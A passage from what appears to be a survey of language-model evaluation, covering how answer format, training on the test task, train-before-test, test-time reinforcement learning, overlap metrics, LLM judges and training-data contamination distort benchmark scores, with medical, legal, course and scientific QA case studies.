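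Sun and Dredze also found that fine-tuning OLMo on classification lowered its scores for writing summaries and questions by 61.4% on average, while training it to write left its classification scores almost unchanged. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. They scored the written outputs with ROUGE-L, so a model that had learned to reply with a one-word label would score badly even if it could still write a good summary. For classification, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, so it didn't have to write anything in a particular style.

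Format can also affect which facts a model can recall. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They began with two extremes, teaching tone and teaching facts. Models trained on 500 to 700 conversations in a particular tone, such as sarcastic or formal, reproduced it so well that another model matched responses to tones with 96.3% accuracy. When trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, the models answered only 11% of questions about those articles correctly.

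The two experiments also differed in how much the model had to learn and in how similar the training was to the test. The tone was taught and tested in conversation, while the facts were taught in articles and tested with questions. The results therefore do not establish that fine-tuning teaches style but not facts. To address this, Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately. They presented facts as questions and answers, as articles or within worked reasoning, with about the same amount of text per fact. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts when its prompt contained the information.

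Accuracy was generally highest when training and test had the same format. Question-and-answer training also worked well for other test formats, and beat training on articles even when the test was to fill a gap in a Wikipedia-style article. Numerical facts were harder to learn than other facts, and accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000. Models that could state a new fact when asked directly often failed to use it as a step in reasoning.

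Fine-tuning on questions and answers is a good way to teach a model facts, so a higher benchmark score afterwards may reflect more than learning the format. But if the test has the same format as the training set, the score will tend to overstate how well the model can use those facts elsewhere.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) also found that gains stayed close to the training tasks. It fine-tuned models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to make decisions such as where to send a bank customer's query. The smaller model improved from 22.2% to 60.5% on that task, and the paper attributes its gains partly to learning to follow the format. Scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, which test broad knowledge and were not in the training data, hardly changed for either model.

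### Training on the test task

Training on the test task can distort comparisons even when no one has deliberately prepared a model for a particular benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term for any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing a pre-training data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. The term does not cover training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is wrong.

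The study compared 56 base models, which are models without later training to follow instructions. Around late 2023, developers began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task, so the researchers split the models at November 2023. They estimated each model's pre-training compute from its size and the amount of text it had seen, and fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

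Here A is accuracy, C is compute, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c_e is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. Adjusting the scores this way moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking.

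To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data. The fine-tuned copies outperformed the untuned ones by a margin similar to that of newer models over older ones. The gap disappeared when both groups were trained further on the same data. Task training can therefore produce a gap of this size, and further training of both groups can remove it, but the experiment cannot show that the newer models got their advantage this way.

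The evidence about multiple choice is more direct. MMLU questions list four options, and the model has to pick one. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually run without listing the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on these two benchmarks, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions, without knowing much more.

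These experiments don't involve the wording of a reference answer, since the model only has to pick an option. In a related result, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that OLMo 7B, early in training, did better on analogies when it could choose between answers than when it had to produce one. The form of a question can therefore lower a model's score on something it is able to do, even if the grader makes no mistakes about wording.

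The maths result is harder to interpret, because working through 600,000 maths problems teaches a model more than how to present an answer. Giving every model that much extra maths training might have closed the gap even if the newer models had seen more mathematics and were really better at it. The result does show that fine-tuning reproduced the newer models' advantage with very little compute compared with pre-training. The models are also old now, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about differences between current models.

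### The train-before-test procedure

The researchers' remedy is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned it into a general procedure and applied it to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks:

1. Choose a benchmark with at least 1,000 training examples, and set aside some data for validation.
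2. Fine-tune each model on the same training examples for five passes, separately at three learning rates.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation data.
4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

Average agreement between the rankings from different benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

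NQ-Open, one of two benchmarks in the set that require the model to write an answer, changed most noticeably. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. In the original ranking, GPT-2, a model from 2019, was slightly above Qwen2 7B, a much stronger model from 2024. After training, Qwen2 7B was tenth and GPT-2 was 49th. Gemma 2 9B was first both times, and its instruction-tuned version rose from 17th to second. Much of the change is probably due to answer format, because models trained as assistants tend to answer in sentences, but the study did not measure match rates.

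Fine-tuning could make benchmarks agree on a ranking of models that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025 before any fine-tuning. For base models, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78), which is good evidence against this concern. For models trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

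The rankings also became less specific. After training, the two medical benchmarks agreed with the general question-answering benchmarks as closely as they did with each other (0.81 and 0.80). A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before training, and that factor rose with pre-training compute. In Messick's terms, the procedure improves convergent validity but shows little sign of discriminant validity. It may be a good way to choose a model for further training, but its medical ranking is weak evidence of medical knowledge in particular.

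Zhang and colleagues present the result as a measure of a model's potential, to be read alongside its performance without fine-tuning. Someone who wants to use a model as it is still needs to know how it performs without fine-tuning. The procedure also can't be applied to benchmarks that have no training data or to commercial models whose developers don't let outsiders fine-tune them.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

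The choice of training data is also a problem. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They developed a version of train-before-test that needs only one question with a known answer and uses two stages of reinforcement learning.

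In the first stage, the model repeatedly attempts the one labelled question, writing 32 responses each time. The training makes responses with the correct final answer more likely. This teaches the model what the task looks like and how to present an answer that the program can read.

The second stage uses the benchmark's test questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the responses that agree with it. In the maths experiments, this stage had 300 steps of four questions each. The researchers then scored each model on 32 new responses per question.

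Training on majority votes can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about the correct answer. If 20 of 32 responses to a question are right, the model averages 62.5% on that question, and training pushes this score towards 100%. If only eight are right and 14 share the same wrong answer, training pushes the score towards zero. The average across questions rises as long as the most common answer is usually right, because the model gives an answer it already favoured more consistently, which changes *q* and not just the format.

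Wang and Heckel applied both stages to Qwen2.5-Math base models and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After every model went through both stages, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model outscored several fine-tuned versions. The results were similar for 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four sets of maths problems. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task.

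The published scores came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves with a single prompt and length limit. Some of the narrowing could therefore come from the change in testing conditions. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model suggest how much:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
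| Fine-tuned version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |

The gap shrank by 43.7 points, 39.9 from the base model's rise and 3.7 from the fine-tuned version's fall. The base score of 0.6 is almost useless as a measure of mathematical ability, like the zero that Qwen3.5-4B got when it left out the required answer line. The table doesn't show how many of the 39.9 points came from readable answers and how many from better ones.

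DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception, because the version in this study kept a consistent lead over the base model after both had been through the two stages. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller models on the outputs of R1, which include long written-out reasoning. Models trained this way tend to write at length, so the limit of 3,072 tokens per response should, if anything, have put the distilled model at a disadvantage. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong model can improve reasoning in ways that task familiarity does not explain.

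This result limits how far Gudibande and colleagues' study generalises, because imitation can transfer more than style, at least when the stronger model's outputs show how to solve the kind of problem in the test. The result fits their observation that imitation works better when the data match the task, and it does not contradict their finding that broad chat data added little factual knowledge. However, the distilled model may have had more practice than the short alignment could give the base model, so part of its remaining lead could still come from familiarity.

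### Whether alignment teaches the task

Reinforcement learning on the test questions might itself teach the models mathematics. The base model would then have caught up by learning during the evaluation, and its final score would not measure what it could do before that training.

To test for overfitting, Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH500 into two halves of 250 questions. They ran the second stage on one half and compared each model's accuracy on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half, so the models had not simply settled on answers to particular questions.

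*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) reached a similar result with an older method. Pre-training language models on the unlabelled texts of a test set biased their scores by less than 1% on average in each of 25 text-classification tasks. But this training does not reward any particular answer, so the result is only indirect support.

The split-half check answers only part of the objection. It can detect learning that is specific to certain questions, but it cannot distinguish practice with a format from a real improvement in mathematics. If the training had taught the models a general method for solving such problems, they would have improved equally on both halves.

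The first stage uses only one labelled question, so it can't teach much mathematics, and any gain from it probably reflects format and other kinds of familiarity. When Wang and Heckel ran the stages separately on MATH500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second stage, majority voting, helped more than the single question did, and using both worked best. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from giving correct answers more consistently. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends partly on the definition. It helps a user who asks a question once, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

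The same ambiguity applies to the fine-tuned versions. Their developers may also have made them more consistent, and the two-stage method may then have given the base model the same benefit. Their lead over the base model disappeared, which shows that much of the improvement is possible without a large set of correct answers, but not that the improvement was only in presentation.

Rescoring the base model's original responses with a more lenient program would show how much of the gain came from *c*. Testing the aligned model on different kinds of maths problem, without further training, would help show whether the rest came from a general skill.

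Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a clinical benchmark, where a model diagnoses a patient from records. Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma 4B, which was already trained on medical data, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The aligned 4B and 8B Qwen3 models did about as well as the doctors in an earlier study. But the models had been trained on the test cases, so these results are a poor guide to how they would do on cases they had not trained on.

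Majority voting can also fail. When the researchers skipped the first stage for one small Qwen model on this benchmark, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. Because nearly all its responses matched the majority, the model received almost the full reward for a useless answer. The method also requires answers that a program can easily group as the same or different. Wang and Heckel say that it does not suit code for this reason, and the difficulty would be similar for a paragraph of medical or legal advice.

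## Cases from medical, legal and course question answering

Most of the studies described so far tested how wording affects scores. The effect also appears in evaluations with other purposes, such as choosing a model for medical questions or entering a competition. These evaluations are less controlled because the systems differ in many ways at once, but their answers and references are the kind that evaluators use in practice.

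### Overlap and judged quality in medical answers

In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Avi-ad Buskila compared four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with a small commercial model, GPT-4.1-nano. Each model answered 50 questions from MedQuAD, whose reference answers come from health websites, and 50 from MedicationQA, which covers medicines. Buskila asked each question ten times and told the models to answer in at most six sentences. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1 for factual correctness and clinical safety.

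These are the MedQuAD results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Token F1 | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.287 (0.264–0.311) | 0.848 | 0.565 (0.480–0.643) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.266 (0.241–0.291) | 0.848 | 0.733 (0.656–0.798) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.245 (0.225–0.267) | 0.845 | 0.460 (0.371–0.554) |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.244 (0.224–0.263) | 0.846 | 0.452 (0.369–0.545) |
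| Gemma 3 12B | 0.238 (0.218–0.258) | 0.843 | 0.580 (0.477–0.669) |

Llama had the highest F1, but the judge put GPT-4.1-nano well ahead, and BERTScore barely separated any of the five. The F1 intervals for Llama and GPT-4.1-nano overlap a lot, so Llama's lead on F1 could be chance. The safer conclusion is that F1 missed a large difference in judged quality, not that it reversed the ranking. Llama and Gemma 3 12B are a cleaner example, because their F1 intervals don't overlap and yet the judge scored them about the same. (The ten runs per question add less than they seem to. The intervals come from resampling the 50 questions.)

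Buskila suggests that GPT-4.1-nano restructures its answers more and so moves further from the reference's phrasing. Answer length could also be a factor. MedQuAD references are often much longer than six sentences, and F1 against a long reference tends to rise as the answer gets longer. This is because the extra words add matches while the combined length of the two texts grows only slightly. Comparing the lengths of the models' answers would help separate the two explanations.

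One MedQuAD question asks about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a condition in which benign growths form on the bones. The reference answer and GPT-4.1-nano both named the genes EXT1 and EXT2, while the medically trained MedGemma named a different gene, GNAS. MedGemma still scored slightly higher on F1 (0.27 against 0.25) and ROUGE-L (0.16 against 0.15). The judge gave MedGemma an average of 0.00 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.92.

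The gene names make little difference to F1 because they are only a few words in a long text. If an answer has 100 words and the reference has 200, each extra shared word adds 2/300 to the score. Naming both genes once therefore adds about 0.013, the same as matching any two words of generic phrasing.

This item shows that a wrong answer can outscore a right one on real medical text, but not how often that happens, because Buskila picked it from a ranked list of candidates to illustrate the pattern. The score differences are also tiny, so the item is better evidence that overlap scores fail to penalise a wrong gene than that they favour one. The general weakness of such scores is well known in medicine. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues note in *MORQA*, a benchmark for testing scoring methods on open-ended medical questions, that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore often do poorly at telling good answers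 apart.

These results all depend on the judge. To test its consistency, Buskila had it score a sample of answers five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from repeated judging, was 0.94 on MedQuAD (22 answers) and 0.69 on MedicationQA (25 answers). The judge could still make the same error each time, and no clinician checked its verdicts.

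One MedicationQA item asks whether alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, can lower blood pressure. According to the reference, it worked as well as a standard blood-pressure drug in emergency patients with very high readings. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and received an average score of 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano answered that doctors don't typically use or recommend the drug for high blood pressure, and received 0.04. Buskila treats this as a judge favouring the less cautious answer because it agreed with a narrow reference. That seems only partly fair, since "yes" answers the question more directly. Still, GPT-4.1-nano's statement is compatible with the reference, and a score near zero is harsh. The problem here is the reference's content rather than its phrasing, so a judge that ignored wording completely could make the same mistake.

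### Rewriting answers in the clinicians' register

ArchEHR-QA 2026 was a competition on questions that patients ask about their hospital stay. In the answer-writing task, a system received a patient's question and an excerpt from the hospital's notes, and wrote an answer of at most 75 words. The organisers compared it with an answer that a clinician had written. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) lists the official measures:

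- BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore
- SARI, a measure from text simplification that looks at which words the answer keeps, adds and deletes relative to the source
- AlignScore, which uses a trained model to estimate whether one text supports another
- MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts in two texts

The overall scores that teams published equal the plain average of these six, with ROUGE-L as the version of ROUGE.

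Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, measured how far their system's style was from the clinicians'. The system used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For each of the 20 development cases, they computed 45 features of the model's answer and the clinician's, covering vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, style, tone and clinical communication. Examples include average word length, the share of verbs in the passive voice, and the number of hedging phrases. The distance between the two styles is the average over all features of

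|model − clinician| / SD of the clinicians' values

Dividing by the standard deviation puts features with different units on one scale. For example, if clinicians averaged 18 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 4, a model that averaged 20 would be 0.5 standard deviations away on that feature. Every feature counts equally, although some, such as the three readability formulas, measure nearly the same thing.

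The team's submitted answers were about as long as the clinicians', but eight features differed significantly. The model's prose was about three US school grades harder to read, with longer words and a smaller share of function words such as "of" and "was" (34.2% against 40.9%). Using fewer function words may reduce the overlap somewhat, because they are among the words most likely to appear in both texts.

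After the deadline, Arvan and colleagues tried a three-step version. The model first wrote an answer without a length limit, then rewrote it in a clinical register, and finally cut it to 75 words.

| | Clinicians | Submitted version | Version with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clinicians' style | – | 0.519 | 0.381 |
| Official overall score | – | 32.21 | 34.09 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.72 | 13.87 | 12.52 |
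| Words per sentence | 17.98 | 19.88 | 19.17 |
| Uses of "the patient" per answer | 1.55 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The style moved closer to the clinicians' overall, though not on every feature, and the score rose by 1.88 points. It is unclear whether the change in style raised the score, because Arvan and colleagues give the six component scores only for the submitted version, and nobody with clinical training rated either version. Since the score is an average of six components, the rise amounts to about 11 points in total across them. All of it could have come from BLEU, ROUGE-L and SARI, or some could have come from better coverage of the medical facts. The new version also dropped the length limit from the first step, which might have changed what the model included. The evidence comes from 20 cases that the team had already used to refine its prompts.

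The paper suggests that register is separable from factual accuracy, but showing this would require measuring the accuracy of both versions. Easier reading may itself benefit patients, so the rewriting is not necessarily a way of gaming the score. However, the extra 1.88 points are not evidence of better medical content.

Another team's entry gives a clearer view of the components. *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system based on Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. The team fine-tuned it on 30,000 samples from a clinical question-answering collection, and then on the 20 development cases so that it would learn the style of answer the task called for. These are the two teams' scores on the 2026 test set:

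| Measure | Arvan and colleagues | *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.12 | 9.42 | +3.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 24.18 | 27.04 | +2.86 |
| SARI | 57.24 | 55.42 | −1.82 |
| BERTScore | 41.80 | 43.00 | +1.20 |
| AlignScore | 24.53 | 25.28 | +0.75 |
| MEDCON | 37.52 | 37.04 | −0.48 |
| Overall | 31.90 | 32.87 | +0.97 |

The small model's one-point lead depends on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Without them, the averages are 40.3 for the GPT-based system and 40.2 for the small model. Tuning on the clinicians' answers would produce this pattern if it mainly taught the model their phrasing. But the two systems differ in almost every other way too, and one point is a small lead on a test set of 47 cases.

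Some teams also had to develop their systems without MEDCON, the measure closest to medical content. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports development experiments that used only the other measures because the team couldn't run MEDCON locally.

### Course style as a goal

Sometimes an evaluator wants a model to copy the reference's wording. In *AI University*, Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a graduate course on the finite element method, a numerical technique used in many engineering simulations, and wanted it to answer in the style of the course. They used GPT-4o to write 4,648 questions and answers from the textbook, lecture transcripts and assignments, then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on most of them and kept 465 for testing.

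GPT-4o then compared the tuned model's test answers with those of the original model, using two prompts. With the first, it judged only form, meaning whether an answer used the same terms and phrases as the professor's answer, put the ideas in the same order and gave the same examples. With the second, it judged accuracy, completeness and agreement with the professor's key ideas, "even if phrased differently or in a different order".

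| Verdict | Form prompt | Content prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model better | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| Original model better | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Both equally good | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Neither acceptable | 45.4% | 20.9% |

When the judge picked a winner, it chose the tuned model 84% of the time on form and 62% of the time on content. The team also compared embeddings of the texts, which are supposed to capture meaning. By that measure, the tuned model's answer was closer to the reference on 86% of questions, which is much nearer to the judge's figure for form than to its figure for content.

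Human ratings were closer to the content verdict. Four of the paper's authors compared answers to 100 real student questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the tuned model 47% of the time and the original 25%, so the tuned model won 65% of the comparisons that had a winner. The training therefore seems to have improved more than just the form of the answers, but the improvement was smaller than the form prompt or the text representations would suggest.

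Matching the course's vocabulary is a fair goal when students need that vocabulary. One test question was about two vectors that the course calls "c" and "d bar". The original model said they hold stiffness coefficients and forces. The tuned model gave the course's meaning, which is the degrees of freedom at each point of the mesh. For a student on this course, an answer that gets the notation wrong is incorrect, so in Messick's terms the notation is part of the construct.

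Asking for the same order and the same examples is harder to justify, since a student may learn just as much from a different example. GPT-4o wrote the references from the course material, although the judge's prompt described each one as the professor's answer. A high mark for form therefore partly reflects a resemblance to GPT-4o. Shojaei and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o both to write the references and to judge the answers may have introduced some bias.

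A score that measures form is misleading as evidence of engineering knowledge. On 80 student questions, raters found GPT-5's answers accurate and complete enough 92.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the tuned model. The team also used each model to draft answers for the full assistant, which checks the draft against retrieved course material and rewrites it. The course instructor, who rated fit with the course, preferred the version with the tuned model in 73.75% of cases and the version with GPT-5 in 10%. The other raters, who judged correctness and usefulness, found the two versions equally good 70% of the time. Everyone could recognise the models from their style, so the ratings of the two versions weren't really blind.

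### Choosing the main measure

An evaluator who computes many scores still has to choose which ones to rank by. In one task at the 2026 LongEval competition, systems answered scientific questions, each from a fixed set of ten papers. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, describe ROUGE and BERTScore as the headline measures of answer quality. That is slightly unfair to the organisers, who released 33 measures. According to Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, the organisers recommended a smaller set that covers different aspects of a system. One of the 33 is nugget coverage, the share of key pieces of information ("nuggets") that an answer contains.

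The choice matters, as these results on 47 questions show. The BERTScores are on a rescaled version that can go below zero.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.308 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.443 |
| Yang and Wu's best pipeline, with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Organisers' simple baseline | 0.082 | −0.118 | 0.124 |

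GPT-5.5 had the highest similarity to the references, but Claude and a pipeline built on a smaller GPT model both covered far more of the nuggets. On BERTScore, GPT-5.5 and Claude had almost the same recall (0.210 and 0.217), but GPT-5.5 had much higher precision (0.242 against 0.097). Claude's answers therefore matched the content of the references about as well but included more text with no close counterpart there. That text could be useful detail, padding or just different phrasing. Nugget coverage has the opposite bias because, as with token recall, extra text can't lower it.

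Two of Yang and Wu's runs used effectively the same settings and covered nearly the same share of nuggets (0.334 and 0.338), but their ROUGE-L scores were 0.147 and 0.155. Yang and Wu attribute the gap mainly to the wording of the final answers. All nine of their scored pipelines fell between 0.147 and 0.167, so this gap was 40% of the whole range. The pipeline with the highest ROUGE-L covered only 29% of the nuggets.

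Similarity scores can also penalise a system for declining to answer. Michaels and Johnson built a pipeline that abstained when the retrieved text didn't contain an answer. Its BERTScore was 0.076, compared with 0.118 for their simpler pipeline, and they argue that the benchmark penalises a safer kind of failure. Nugget coverage was also lower, at 0.152 compared with 0.210, and an abstention can't contain any nuggets. Replacing similarity scores with a content measure therefore wouldn't fix the problem, and an evaluator who values abstention has to score it separately.

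*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives overlap a much smaller role. The paper tests 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 that require a written answer. It reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore for the written answers but treats them as "supporting signals". Its main measure is a correctness score, averaged over two LLM judges that compare each answer with an expert's. Three quarters of that score is an F1 over factual claims and one quarter is a similarity between text representations, so general resemblance to the expert's answer still has some influence.

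BERTScore would have been nearly useless for ranking these models. It ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717, while the correctness score ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B both had a BERTScore of 0.712, but Gemini had a correctness score of 0.447 and Qwen had 0.340. Gemini also answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for Qwen.

Manrique and colleagues also checked their results against human marks. A third judge, GPT-5.4, assessed answers to 350 of the questions idea by idea. A legal expert, with two students who looked up the citations, then marked 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with the human ranking and at 0.97 with the main correctness score. Its absolute marks were much less reliable. It rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a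 practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the human team.

Moving away from overlap didn't remove the influence of length. Models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher correctness scores (a correlation of 0.78), and Manrique and colleagues warn that length may confound comparisons between models, since a longer answer can include more claims that match the reference. But the stronger models also wrote more. Answer length can't affect the multiple-choice results, which ranked the models in almost the same order as the written answers did (a correlation of 0.94). Length therefore probably doesn't explain much of the ranking, though it could still affect the size of the gaps between their scores.

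In legal question answering, citing the wrong law is the error comparable to naming the wrong gene. GPT-5.4 checked 5,140 numbered citations in the models' answers and rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as pointing to a provision that doesn't exist. When the human team looked up the citations, their judgment of whether an answer contained a bad one matched GPT-5.4's in 91% of cases. Overlap scores and averages over claims both give little weight to a single wrong article number, which is a good reason to report citation errors separately, as this benchmark does.

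## Tests of the knowledge and reasoning behind a matching answer

In the score formula, *q* counts an answer as correct however the model arrived at it. A model can give the right year because it knows about the treaty or because it saw the same question in training. On a problem with several steps, it can reach the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out. A grader that looks only at the final answer cannot detect these differences, even if it is never misled by wording. To investigate how a model reached its answers, researchers compare results on questions that do and don't overlap with the training data, change the questions, repeat them, or grade the written steps as well as the answer.

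### Questions seen in training

A benchmark's training and test questions usually come from the same source, so the same question can appear in both sets. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three benchmarks of short factual questions (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and WebQuestions). No question appeared word for word in both sets. But they compared 1,000 test questions from each benchmark with training questions that had similar answers, and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training set. Most of the paraphrases differed by only a word or two. For example, one test question asked which actor played Pink in "pink floyd the wall", and the training version had "the movie the wall" instead. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set.

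They then scored several systems separately on each group of questions. These are the exact-match scores on NQ-Open:

| System | All questions | Question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
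| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The system in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its stored answer. It scored slightly higher overall than BART, a language model fine-tuned on the same training set. Repeated questions made up about a third of the test set but supplied roughly 45% of FiD's score and more than 80% of BART's. The overall scores also don't show that T5-11B, which answers without looking anything up, beat FiD on repeated questions but trailed it by 25 points on questions with new answers.

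For T5-11B and BART, a low score in the last column mostly shows missing knowledge. The top three systems can search Wikipedia, so their failures there more likely mean that they didn't find the right passage or misread it. But these questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are rarer in this group. The references may also be harder to match. One is "1,020 – 1,080 kg", and a system that knew the weight but had never seen it written this way would probably fail exact match. Part of the drop could therefore come from the match rate *c* rather than from *q*.

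Today's language models learn from far more text than one benchmark's training set, and few developers publish that text. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model to solve a test item but are worded differently from it. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another coding benchmark. Developers' usual filters mainly detect shared strings of text. All the filters they tried, combined, removed 11% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and less than 1% of those for MBPP.

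To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the questions with duplicates and on those without. In a more realistic test, each duplicated question had only four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the questions without duplicates than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model's score fell.

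The split that Lewis and colleagues used would not have detected this effect. It detects when a model does better on questions it has seen, but here Olmo 3 improved equally on both halves, so it cannot have been relying on memory of particular questions. Familiarity with the task is a likelier explanation. The training answers also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a better method for this kind of puzzle.

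It is less clear that the method works only on MuSR. Scores on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that set (28%, against 24% by chance). Training on reworded MBPP coding problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues studied reasoning and code, and results may differ for factual questions, because learning one fact rarely helps a model learn another.

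A model doesn't necessarily remember test questions that were in its training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on three full copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them. That was 10.8 points more than the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data, but still far from perfect recall. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%. Overlap is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but only testing the model itself can show how much to doubt it.

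### Changed questions

Changing the question tests the model without requiring knowledge of its training data. Two older reading comprehension studies did this in opposite ways. Jia and Liang, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), added a sentence to SQuAD passages that looked relevant to the question but did not affect the answer. Gardner and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), had experts on each dataset make small edits to its test items that usually changed the answer.

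The two designs detect different faults. A model that has memorised the original answer and ignores everything else would pass Jia and Liang's test, because the answer stays the same, but would fail on a contrast set. A model that picks whichever sentence shares the most words with the question could fail Jia and Liang's test but pass on a contrast set.

The meaning of a failure also depends on whether the model was given a passage containing the facts. Suppose an evaluator changes the treaty question to "When was the treaty ratified?" and the model still answers 1951. If the passage gives both dates, the model has misread the question or the passage. If there is no passage, the model may not have learned the ratification date, and the edit has replaced one test of knowledge with another, possibly harder one.

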